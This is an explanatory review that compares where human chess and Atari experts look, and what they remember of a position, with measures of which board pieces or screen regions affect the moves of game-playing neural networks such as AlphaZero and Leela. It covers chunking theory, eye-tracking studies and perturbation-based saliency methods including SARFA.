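# Do superhuman game agents attend to what human experts attend to, and does it matter?

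## What is being compared: game agents, human experts and three meanings of attention

Computer programs have beaten the best human chess players since 1997 and the best Go players since the 2010s. Many of the strongest now choose moves with the help of neural networks, which learn from millions of games and output a move without explaining it. Psychologists have long recorded where expert players look and what they remember of a position, and computer scientists have begun to measure which parts of the board a network's choice depends on. Comparing these findings can show whether a program that outplays every human also responds to what a human would respond to, which matters for how well people can follow, check or learn from it.

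In a game between two chess programs, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, Stockfish played White and had a rook on b3 with its own pawn directly behind it on b2. Leela trapped the rook by pushing a pawn to b4. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation turned negative only several moves later, and Leela won. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) ran a larger network of the kind Leela had used on the same position. It gave the pawn push a probability of 37%, the highest of any move. When they removed the b2 pawn so that the rook could retreat, the probability of the push fell to 4.76% and the estimated chance of a Black win fell from 40.3% to 17.1%, even though White now had one pawn fewer.

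A master might look at the rook and the squares around it, and might glance at the b2 pawn or not look at it at all. An eye tracker would record where the master's eyes rested and for how long, but not whether the pawn counted in the decision, because a strong player can take in a pawn without looking straight at it. A network has no gaze to record, but an experimenter can remove the pawn and measure the effect on the network's move, which is a different kind of evidence from where a player looked.

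### From a board to a move

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, set the pattern for most of the networks in this field, and Leela is an open-source re-creation of it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as a function with two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here *s* is the position. The policy **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value *v* is a single number that estimates the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

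AlphaZero's network receives the position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids. Twelve grids mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, and others carry details such as castling rights (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). No grid marks a pawn as weak or a king as unsafe. Twenty layers of computation transform the grids into new sets of numbers, called activations, and two small final networks turn the last of these into the policy and the value. Newer Leela networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and process each of the 64 squares roughly as a language model processes a word.

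A program can play the move with the highest policy probability, but at full strength it searches first. AlphaZero and Leela use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the tree of continuations in many short walks. At each step of a walk, the program favours moves with a high policy probability, good values so far and few visits. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages the result into the values of the moves that led there. The program then plays the move with the most visits. The policy makes this search selective. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

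Most research on what these programs respond to leaves out search, which complicates any comparison with people. McGrath and colleagues say they studied the network to capture the intuitive side of chess and set calculation aside. A master who thinks for a minute uses both intuition and calculation. A difference between that master and a single pass through a network may therefore come from the missing search rather than from what the network has learned about chess.

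The network learns through self-play. It starts with random parameters and plays both sides of game after game, choosing each move by search. After each game the training procedure adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term measures the gap between the actual result *z* and the predicted value. The second penalises the policy for departing from **π**, the move probabilities that the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. Search usually improves on the raw policy, so training the policy to match **π** usually makes it slightly better, and the next round of search starts from that improved policy.

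AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and self-play, without human games. Its ancestor AlphaGo learned at first from databases of games, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. Self-play can still lead to human-like chess, since the board and the rules are the same for everyone. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve most popular human openings and played it frequently during training. If a human idea turns up inside a network trained only by self-play, it did not come from imitating human games.

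Some chess networks provide a less clean test because their training drew on human chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network on positions from 10 million human games, with Stockfish's evaluations as the target. Stockfish's own evaluation network learned from an earlier version of Stockfish that contained human chess heuristics. Agreement between the 2024 network and a grandmaster would therefore be less surprising.

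### How strong the agents are

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses, by amounts that depend on the opponent's rating. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated *A* should score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)) points a game against a player rated *B*. A 100-point rating lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Human ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

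A rating applies only to the pool of opponents the player faced. Ruoss and colleagues tested their largest network, which plays without search, on the chess server Lichess, where it reached 2895 in fast games against people and 2299 against other programs. They suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost games that programs would keep playing, the two pools seldom meet, and programs may punish tactical slips more severely.

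AlphaZero and Leela are clearly superhuman when they use search. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of its 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person. Leela, using the network design that Monroe and colleagues describe, has since won three Top Chess Engine Championship events in which Stockfish also competed.

AlphaZero and Leela both play much worse without search. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament among programs in which AlphaZero was rated 2470 with 400 search simulations per move, 1992 when it chose moves by value alone, and 1777 when it played the policy's first choice. The corresponding ratings for Leela were 2858, 2418 and 2292. These ratings are based on games between programs, so they aren't comparable to a grandmaster's rating.

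Researchers often call Leela's network alone grandmaster-level, as Lin, Jin and colleagues do in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). The label is roughly fair. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report a Lichess rating above 2600 for the policy network they studied. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the same network as a Lichess bot, with some randomness in its first five moves, and obtained ratings between about 2100 and 2300. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy performed as well as the network that had earned a rating of 2895 against people. The network alone is therefore very strong, but the claim of superhuman play depends on combining it with search.

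The Atari studies are another matter. Atari video games are a standard test for learning agents, and they supply much of the evidence that compares human gaze directly with a program's sensitivity to the screen. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, recorded the eye movements of four people across 20 games. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used those recordings to study agents in six games. In one of the six, Freeway, the agents played almost perfectly. In the other five they scored below the people:

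| Game | Agents' best score (Guo and colleagues) | Average human score in 15 minutes (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 350 | 440 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,000 | 28,031 |
| Seaquest | 1,800 | 52,774 |
| Frostbite | 320 | 31,732 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 38,715 |

The human "experts" were amateurs who knew the games, and they had unusual help because the game paused at every frame until they pressed a key. Much stronger agents exist. For Asterix, *CR-Eyes* (2026) lists a score of 441,763 for the agent Dreamer, against 135,000 for the best 15-minute human run in Atari-HEAD. But one person in that dataset, given up to two hours to play, reached the game's maximum score of 1,000,000. Whether an Atari agent counts as superhuman can therefore depend on how long the human is allowed to play. This question does not arise in most of the games that Guo and colleagues studied, and where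 their agents and people differ, the people are usually the better players.

### Three things called attention

Human attention can be overt or covert. Overt attention shows in where the eyes point. They settle briefly on one place, which is called a fixation, then jump to the next. Covert attention goes to things a person is not looking at directly, either at the edge of vision or held in memory. An eye tracker records only overt attention, so Guo and colleagues conclude that looking at an object is good evidence that it matters, but not looking at it is poor evidence that it doesn't. Players can also look at the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues show a player of Freeway, with the game running at full speed, watching a red car about a fifth of a second before a pink one runs over the chicken the player is steering. The pink car was the most important object on the screen, and a gaze record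 would have missed it.

When researchers describe what a game agent attends to, they often mean causal importance, which is how much the output changes when someone alters part of the input. The experiment with the b2 pawn measured this. A saliency map shows these scores over the board or screen, and Guo and colleagues note that people often treat it as the agent's "attention map". That phrase can mislead because a chess network receives all 64 squares at once and in equal detail, so it never has to choose where to look.

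Transformers add a technical use of the word. In each layer, every square's representation draws on those of the others, and attention weights set the proportions. The weight that square *i* gives to square *j* is

*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ)

where *e*ᵢⱼ is a score computed from the current contents of the two squares, usually with an adjustment for where they lie on the board. The weights for each square add up to one. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 360 units, called attention heads, that each compute a full table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 such weights.

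A large attention weight can fall on a square with nothing important on it. Monroe and Chalmers found many heads whose weights trace the moves of one type of piece, even after the last such piece has left the board. The size of a weight also doesn't measure its causal importance. Jenner and colleagues singled out one weight in one head, which links the destination of the best move to that of the player's next move. Setting it to zero could damage the network's choice more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together, although it was the largest weight in the head in only 29.8% of their puzzles.

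Attending to something, in any of these senses, also differs from encoding it. A network encodes a fact if its activations carry the information, which researchers test with small trained models called probes. McGrath and colleagues warn that their own probes show correlation, not cause. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each layer, and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output had a different one, so the solution was present in the network without deciding the move. Similarly, a human player may be able to rebuild a whole position from memory, including pieces that played no part in choosing the move.

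### Two readings of a mismatch

A piece can have great causal importance for a network's choice of move even when human experts have little reason to look at it. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela's network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate and which a master would have little reason to look at, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%.

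One reading is that the network chooses moves differently from a master. We might expect this, because the network learned without human teachers, takes in the whole board in one pass, and has no narrow centre of sharp vision to move around the board. On this view, the g2 pawn does affect the network's choice, and the measurement has detected something foreign to human play.

The mismatch may instead be an artifact of the method. Removing the g2 pawn also empties the square in front of White's king, so the test compares two different positions and may be weak evidence of the pawn's role in the first. Lin and colleagues partly answered this objection by leaving the board unchanged and switching off an internal signal that marks a pawn on g2, and the mating move rose to 90.6%. But an edited activation may be a state that ordinary play never produces. The human side of the comparison is also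 flawed, since gaze records leave out covert attention, and Guo and colleagues add that people probably play for rewards other than the score.

Differences in skill complicate both readings. An Atari agent may overlook an enemy that every human player watches simply because it plays badly. A mismatch tells us something about superhuman play only if the version of the agent that researchers measured plays better than the people it is compared with. A real difference should also persist when researchers change the measuring method, whereas an artifact should shrink or appear on other squares. If the difference is real, it should also help predict where the program and a human master will choose different moves.

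## Where expert chess players look and what they remember

Psychologists tested what chess masters remember long before they could record exactly where masters look. The memory experiments led to a theory of chess skill, which most of the later eye-tracking studies were designed to test.

### Rebuilding a position from memory

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, including grandmasters, to think aloud while they chose a move. Strong players considered about as many moves as weaker ones and looked about as far ahead, but they spent their time on better moves. Strong and weaker players differed much more clearly when de Groot showed them an unfamiliar position for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and accuracy dropped sharply below master level.

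Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player had five seconds to look at a position with 24 to 26 pieces, taken from the middle of a real game. The master then placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random over the board, the master lost his whole advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

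So the master did not have a better memory in general. *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001) mentions an experiment in which children who played chess well remembered chess positions better than adult novices did, but the adults remembered more digits.

The master recalled 16 pieces, still well short of the 23 or 24 de Groot reported. Chase and Simon blamed their choice of positions, some of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of these. On nine calmer positions from a book of puzzles, he scored 81%, against 49% for the club player and 33% for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine games within a second, but scored only slightly higher on those (83%) than on the rest (79%).

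Chase and Simon explained the master's advantage with the idea of a chunk, a familiar group of pieces that a player recognises and stores as one unit. Short-term memory holds only a handful of units, so if a master has room for about five and still recalls 20 or more pieces, each unit must contain four or five. A random board contains few familiar groups, so the master has to store its pieces one at a time, like everyone else.

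Chase and Simon filmed the players placing the pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. In one task, the players copied a position that stayed in view beside an empty board, glancing at it as often as they liked. They usually placed each piece from a single glance within two seconds of the last, while a fresh glance took about three. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds in the memory test as a boundary between chunks. In support of this rule, two pieces placed in quick succession tended to be related in several ways at once, such as standing side by side, sharing a colour and defending each other. The relations between pieces separated by a long pause were much closer to chance.

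The chunks were smaller than the theory required. In middle-game positions the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the club player and 2.4 for the beginner, and his later chunks shrank to about two. He also recalled more chunks, 7.7 compared with 5.7 and 5.3, although the theory had predicted roughly equal numbers. He may have linked chunks into larger structures, or filled in some squares from his knowledge of where pieces usually stand. De Groot had pointed out that people can get more than 44% of a position right by putting down a typical one from master play, so a recall score partly measures how well someone guesses.

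Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon later developed the idea of larger structures into template theory. A template is a large pattern from a familiar type of position, such as the one that usually follows a certain opening. It has a fixed core of pieces and open slots that the player can quickly fill with the details of the current position. Templates add to an expert's store of small chunks, which an early estimate put at 50,000 to 100,000.

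The result on random boards also needed correcting. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that stronger players do remember scrambled positions better. Reingold and his co-authors describe the advantage as very small but reliable, and suggest that a few familiar chunks turn up on a random board by chance. If they are right, the correction supports the chunking theory. In *Expert Memory*, Gobet (1998) compared four theories of how chess players remember and found that random and distorted positions were among the best ways to distinguish them. He defended the chunking theory against its critics.

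The content of the chunks matters more than their number for a comparison with game programs. Chase and Simon collected 77 chunks from the master's recall of 14 positions. All but 17 were pawn chains, castled kings with the pieces around them, or clusters of pieces of one colour, and 47 contained a pawn chain. They also identified the 18 strongest attacks in these positions. In 11 of them, the master remembered at least two of the attacking pieces together, such as a queen and rook attacking the enemy king, but the chunk rarely included the piece under attack.

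The master therefore remembered many standard structures, many of which may have no bearing on the best move. The players did not have to choose a move and did not know whose turn it was. If a network's move depends on a piece that a master forgets, or does not depend on a pawn chain that he remembers perfectly, that is only weak evidence that the two would choose a move for different reasons.

### Where the eyes go when a move is needed

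Gaze recordings give more direct evidence of how players choose a move. If experts recognise a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, they should know almost at once which part of it to examine. Reingold, Charness and two co-authors tested this in a separate experiment, in which expert players (average rating 2238) and intermediate players (1786) had to find the best move in five positions. The researchers analysed the first five fixations in each trial, which together last little more than a second. The experts' fixations on pieces were more often on relevant ones than the intermediates' were.

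Experienced players could also produce this result by looking out of habit at crowded or striking parts of the board, where the pieces that matter in a chess problem may happen to stand. To rule this out, Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, made two versions of each of eight problems, identical except that a bishop in one was a knight in the other. The swap changed the best move, and therefore which part of the board mattered. In one version of the third problem, White gives checkmate with a rook on a8, and the relevant squares lie on the left side. In the other, White's best move is a knight to f4, and the relevant and irrelevant regions are reversed.

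An international master who did not take part in the experiment decided which squares were relevant. Each player saw only one version of a problem, so the same squares were relevant for some players and irrelevant for others. A general habit of looking at one part of the board therefore could not produce a preference for the relevant region.

Seventeen experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, took part, along with 24 novices who belonged to clubs but had never played in a rated tournament. Everyone had up to three minutes to choose White's move, as quickly and accurately as possible. Experts found the best move on 93% of trials and novices on 52%. Experts took an average of 29 seconds and novices 42, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

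Sheridan and Reingold analysed gaze only on trials where the player found the best move, so the novices' failures could not explain a difference between the groups. Over a whole trial, both experts and novices looked longer at the relevant region, but the experts' preference appeared sooner. On their first visit to a region, experts made an average of 2.19 fixations if it was relevant and 1.39 if it was not, while novices made 2.05 and 1.98. Within the first five fixations of a trial, experts had already spent more time on the relevant region, and their preference grew with each fixation, while novices showed no preference that early.

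Of all the gaze studies, this one is most like the experiments in which researchers remove a pawn and see how a network's output changes. The two versions differ in only one piece, and the experts' eyes responded to the difference almost immediately. This is good evidence that early gaze depends on the demands of a position and not just its layout. But the problems had to be easy enough for novices to solve, and the experiment compared two large regions near the edges of the board, so it doesn't show which individual pieces the experts used.

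Most of these studies show a flat diagram on a screen, often with the player's chin on a rest. *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2024) instead used a physical board and eye-tracking glasses. Novices, intermediates and experts had up to 150 seconds to find each of eleven forced checkmates, ranging from mate in one to mate in six. Experts made few fixations overall, but they looked more at the squares involved in the mate and the empty squares between pieces than weaker players did. The early focus on relevant squares therefore does not seem to come from using a computer screen.

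In *Effect of visual attention on the outcome of a chess game*, Sukhorukov, Gostilovich and Phan (2026) tested whether gaze can predict who solves a chess puzzle. They recorded the gaze of 30 people on 15 puzzles and turned it into 116 numerical features. Some were general, some described attention to important squares, and some came from maps of where each person had looked. Successful players tended to focus on the critical areas, and 73 of the features were statistically significantly related to success. The best predictive model used features selected separately for each puzzle and was right 89% of the time.

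How good 89% is depends on how often people solved the puzzles, because a model that always predicts the more common outcome is also right more than half the time. With at most 30 attempts at each puzzle and 116 features to choose from, some features will fit by chance. The correlation could also arise because a player who has already seen the solution keeps looking at it while checking it.

### Taking in a piece without looking at it

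Chunk theory also predicts that experts need to look directly at fewer pieces, because they take in a group at a time. Reingold and his co-authors tested this with a task that requires no knowledge of chess. Two versions of a board alternated on a screen, each for one second with a short blank between them, and the player had to spot the one piece whose identity kept changing. Eight experts found the piece faster than eight intermediates and 16 novices when the board came from a real game, but the three groups did not differ reliably on scrambled boards.

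To measure how much of the board each player used, the researchers linked the display to the eye tracker. The display showed only the pieces inside a circle around the player's point of gaze and hid the others behind grey blobs. The program enlarged the circle when the player became slower than normal and shrank it when the player became faster, until it settled near the smallest size that caused no delay. On real positions, the experts' circle ended up far larger than anyone else's, which means they were using pieces much further from where they were looking. On scrambled boards, it was no larger than a novice's.

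In a second task, players saw a black king and one or two other pieces on a nine-square board and judged whether the king was in check. They began each trial looking at the empty centre square. Experts answered in 861 milliseconds on average, with an error rate of 1.3%, while novices took 1,207 milliseconds. Experts answered without moving their eyes on 15.9% of trials, compared with 1.6% for novices. When experts did move their eyes, they looked at pieces less often than novices did and at the gaps between pieces more often. A gaze record would therefore show many of these experts looking at an empty square while they judged the relation between the pieces around it.

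The experts' advantage depended partly on familiar shapes. When letters replaced the usual piece symbols, experts made more fixations and put more of them directly on the pieces. Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011), in *It Takes Two*, found a similar habit in an even simpler task, saying whether a piece was a rook or a knight. Novices looked at the piece, while experts looked beside it or at the centre of the board. When squares and diamonds replaced the chess pieces, experts and novices looked in much the same places. However, the gaze data came from only eleven players, and the test of whether the experts' habit was specific to chess pieces was not statistically significant.

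A full board is a harder test than nine squares seen from the middle. In *A Role of Peripheral Vision in Chess?*, de Winter, Koelmans and colleagues (2023) gave five experts, five intermediates and five novices 20 seconds to memorise each of 30 positions. On most trials the players saw only a circle that followed their gaze, with everything outside it grey. The table gives the average share of pieces they then placed correctly.

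| Width of the visible circle | Experts | Intermediates | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 squares | 39% | 30% | 21% |
| 3.7 squares | 74% | 42% | 34% |
| 5.5 squares | 81% | 48% | 38% |
| 7.4 squares | 81% | 51% | 37% |
| Whole board | 81% | 56% | 34% |

With the smallest circle, the experts lost more than half of their accuracy, and their lead over the novices was no longer statistically reliable. A circle less than four squares wide restored most of the lost accuracy. An earlier study of Chinese chess found the same pattern. De Winter and colleagues warn that these numbers do not measure how far an expert can see, because an expert who recognises part of a position can guess some of the rest. But with only one or two squares visible at a time, the experts apparently couldn't recognise groups of pieces.

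The same 15 people also solved puzzles against the clock. Over the first six puzzles, the experts averaged 12 fixations per puzzle and the novices 74. One expert solved a puzzle with a single winning move in four fixations and 2.65 seconds. He could have looked directly at four pieces at most, so he must have seen any others he used in his peripheral vision, or inferred them.

Experts may find it hard to ignore a piece. Küchelmann and colleagues describe a reaction-time experiment with 42 players, in which a marked or an unmarked piece attacked the king. The unmarked pieces were irrelevant to the task, but they interfered with the experts' answers and not with the novices'. In another experiment, chess positions shown too briefly to be perceived consciously changed how quickly experienced players judged the next position, if it involved a possible check. Novices again showed no effect.

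### Gaze as a standard of comparison

Researchers who use gaze to study thought usually rely on some version of the eye–mind assumption, which comes from research on reading. It originally held that the eye stays on a word for as long as the reader is processing it. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that later work relaxed this rule because the difficulty of one word can lengthen the fixation on the next. Chess studies must also assume that where a player looks reveals whether the player is taking in one piece or a group. Chase and Simon had already warned that eye movements do not reveal what information a player takes from the area the eye is aimed at.

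This makes it hard to compare a gaze record with a network's saliency map. Suppose an expert looks at the empty square between a rook and a king. If the researcher counts only that square, a network that responds to the rook appears to differ from the expert. If the researcher also counts the neighbouring squares, the rook is included, but so is any irrelevant pawn nearby. Küchelmann and colleagues defined their relevant area in three sizes for this kind of reason. For a mate in one, the smallest contained the king, the two attackers and the square where the mating piece lands. The larger ones added more squares along the attackers' lines and then the immediate neighbours.

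Studies also disagree on whether experts' fixations are longer than novices'. De Winter and colleagues found that typical fixations during puzzles lasted 255 milliseconds for experts and 200 for novices. Reingold and colleagues found no difference in their check task, and Hessels and colleagues cite a review of many fields in which experts' fixations were shorter. One likely reason is that experts change what they are doing during a trial. Sheridan and Reingold describe an analysis of the first ten seconds of choosing a move, in which experts made short fixations while they took in the position, then soon switched to longer ones as they worked on the problem. Intermediate players' fixations stayed short for the whole ten seconds. An average over the trial combines both stages, in proportions that depend on the task.

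Findings on how far the eye jumps are no more consistent. Experts made shorter jumps than weaker players in the check task and in de Winter's puzzles, but longer ones in the experiment with five positions. Experts' early preference for relevant pieces has been more consistent. It appeared when players chose a move and when they counted threats, a task in which the experts pulled ahead within three seconds. This preference would be a better basis for comparing experts with a program than the length of fixations or jumps.

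Moves can also hint at where a player was attending, and they are much easier to collect. Leone, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2014), in *The geometry of expertise*, analysed 175,000 three-minute online games between players rated above 1900 and another 175,000 between players rated 1000 to 1400. The weaker players more often replied with a piece within 3.5 squares of where the opponent's piece had just landed, as if the last move had captured their attention. This fits the idea that novices think in terms of nearness and experts in terms of chess relations. But strong players also face strong opponents and reach different positions, so their best reply may more often have been further away.

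In Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, a single international master judged which squares were relevant. A chess program helped to grade the players' moves but not to choose the squares. The result therefore shows that experts soon look where one master thinks they should. If the master overlooks a distant pawn that decides whether the best move works, experts who never look at it will still score well, and a network that responds to it will seem to attend to something irrelevant. Studies that ask experts to mark the important pieces by hand have the same problem, but the gaze data from Atari players don't require anyone to judge in advance what is relevant.

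"Expert" also covers a wide range of skill. Sheridan and Reingold's 17 experts had ratings from 1876 to 2580. By the Elo formula, the weakest should score fewer than two points in a hundred games against the strongest. The average ratings in most of these studies are between about 2100 and 2300, which is very good but far below the best grandmasters. When such a group and a superhuman agent respond to different squares, the world's best players might respond like either one.

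Gaze can also be misleading because experts' knowledge sometimes leads them to look in the wrong place. *Psychological perspectives on expertise* (Campitelli, Connors and colleagues, 2015) describes the Einstellung (German for "mental set") effect, in which the first idea that comes to mind blocks the best solution to a problem. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, studied it with problems that had a familiar, good move in one part of the board and a better move in another. Players who chose the familiar move kept looking at it throughout the trial, while the experts who found the better move gradually managed to look away from the familiar one.

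When the familiar move was a blunder, none of the experts fell for it. The effect therefore seems strongest when the first idea is good enough to play, as an expert's often is, because experts know many patterns that quickly suggest good moves. In such a position, a long fixation on the familiar move reflects what stopped the player from finding a better one. A network that responded to the squares of the better move would correctly differ from that player's gaze.

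## Measuring which pieces matter to a move, and whether experts agree

Monroe and Chalmers used a method called perturbation attribution when they removed the b2 pawn and ran Leela's network again. The method needs only an agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on any program, with or without a neural network. A researcher records how the agent rates each legal move, removes one piece, has the agent rate the moves again, and turns the difference into a score for that piece. The researcher puts the piece back and repeats the process with the next one. The scores form a saliency map, which can be compared with a list of the pieces that human experts consider important.

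The difficult step is turning the difference into a score. A middle-game position may have 30 or 40 legal moves. Removing one piece usually changes the agent's rating of most of them, so the researcher has to decide which changes count.

### Three formulas for one change

In the formulas below, *s* is the original position and *s*′ the position after the removal. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's estimate of how well it will do if it plays move *a*, and *â* is the move it chose.

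Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred small patches of an Atari screen instead of removing pieces. Their agents had a policy and a value, as AlphaZero does, and each received its own score:

*S*(policy) = ½ Σₐ (*u*(*s*, *a*) − *u*(*s*′, *a*))²

*S*(value) = ½ (*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*′))²

Here *u* is a logit, the number a network computes for an action before converting these numbers into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps. The policy score squares the change for each action and adds up the results, so increases and decreases count alike. A patch therefore counts as important if blurring it changes the agent's preference for any action, even one it didn't take.

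In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) painted over whole objects in Ms. Pac-Man with the background colour. They looked only at the chosen action:

*S* = *Q*(*s*, *â*) − *Q*(*s*′, *â*)

A positive score means that the object improves the agent's prospects, and a negative score means that it harms them.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports that neither formula worked well for chess. In its main example, White moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and rook. The move works only because a white knight on a4 guards b6. White's queen on d1 has no part in the plan, but both formulas highlight it because losing a queen makes every move worse. Removing Black's pawn on c6 also changes the policy, because it improves a different bishop move, to b4.

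Puri and colleagues wanted a score that would pick out the knight and leave out the queen and the pawn. Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the ratings into shares that add up to one:

*P*(*s*, *â*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *â*) / Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The drop in the chosen move's share, Δ*p* = *P*(*s*, *â*) − *P*(*s*′, *â*), measures specificity. If every rating falls by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δ*p* is zero.

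They call the other part of the score relevance. It leaves out the chosen move, converts the ratings of the remaining moves into shares in the same way, and measures how far the removal shifts those shares. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. SARFA then combines the two parts with a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

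*K* = 1 / (1 + *D*)

*S* = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

Suppose an agent rates three moves at 2, 1 and 0 and plays the first. The table shows how each formula scores three possible removals, where the ratings are logits and the best rating is the position's value.

| Piece removed | New ratings | Greydanus and colleagues, policy | Greydanus and colleagues, value | Iyer and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
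| A guard that the chosen move needs | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| A queen with no part in the plan | −1, −2, −3 | 13.5 | 4.50 | 3 | 0 |
| A pawn that was holding back a rival move | 2, 2.5, 0 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.46 |

Removing the guard lowers the chosen move's share from 0.665 to 0.307, so Δ*p* is 0.358. The other two ratings do not change, so *D* is 0, *K* is 1 and the SARFA score is 0.53. The queen gets the highest score from both older methods and zero from SARFA. Because the policy formula uses logits, it gives the queen 13.5 even though removing her leaves every move's probability unchanged. With probabilities, the policy score would also be zero.

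SARFA handles the pawn less well. Removing it does not change the chosen move's rating, yet the pawn scores 0.46, nearly as much as the guard. Its removal improves the rival move, which reduces the chosen move's share by 0.306. The relevance term, with *K* at 0.89, lowers the pawn's score only from 0.47 to 0.46. The simpler formula of Iyer and colleagues gives the pawn zero, which is closer to what SARFA was meant to achieve.

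The result also depends on the units. If the agent's evaluations were all multiplied by ten, the guard and the pawn would both score about 0.997. Chess programs can report evaluations in pawns or in hundredths of a pawn, so the choice of scale can determine whether SARFA distinguishes a piece that supports a move from one that only restrains an alternative.

The formulas also differ when removing a piece makes the chosen move more attractive. The older policy and value scores count this as importance, while Iyer and colleagues' formula gives it a negative score. SARFA has no sensible score for it, because Δ*p* falls below zero and the method is supposed to give scores between 0 and 1. In Lin and colleagues' position, removing the g2 pawn had this effect on the mating move. A method that looks only for pieces supporting a move would miss the pawn, even though it made a large difference to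 the network.

### What a removal cannot measure

Every formula of this kind scores a piece by removing it, so it can't score anything that can't be removed. The kings get no score because a program can't evaluate a chess position without a king. Empty squares can't be removed either. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA therefore misses the importance of open lines and vacant squares, although experts often look at the gaps between pieces.

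Removing pieces one at a time also fails when two pieces do the same job. If two knights guard b6 and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero, but an expert would probably say the move depends on them.

Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur partly because covering part of the picture with something like a grey square might add new information. Chess has no equivalent of a blur, so removing a piece always creates a different position, as it did with the g2 pawn. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) argue in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* that removing or adding one piece can change a position so much that the piece's own contribution becomes hard to isolate.

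### Comparing the scores with experts' marks

To test SARFA against human judgement, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces they considered important to that move, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it.

These marks are considered judgements about why a given move works, although the dataset's web page, *Chess Saliency Dataset*, describes them as "what experts actually pay attention to". A player might mark a distant bishop they saw only from the corner of their eye, or leave out a piece they stared at before rejecting a different move. The marks therefore complement the gaze records from Sheridan and Reingold's puzzles but can't replace them.

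The researchers used ROC curves to compare each formula's scores with the marks. Pieces that score above a cut-off count as important. As the cut-off falls, the curve plots the share of marked pieces found against the share of unmarked pieces wrongly included. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

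SARFA identified the marked pieces better than either older method, with an area of 0.92. Its harmonic mean of specificity and relevance also did better than either measure alone or three other ways of combining them. The area was still 0.92 when Puri and colleagues deleted a random unmarked piece from each puzzle. The overall ranking is therefore fairly stable, although an average over 100 puzzles could hide large changes in a few of them.

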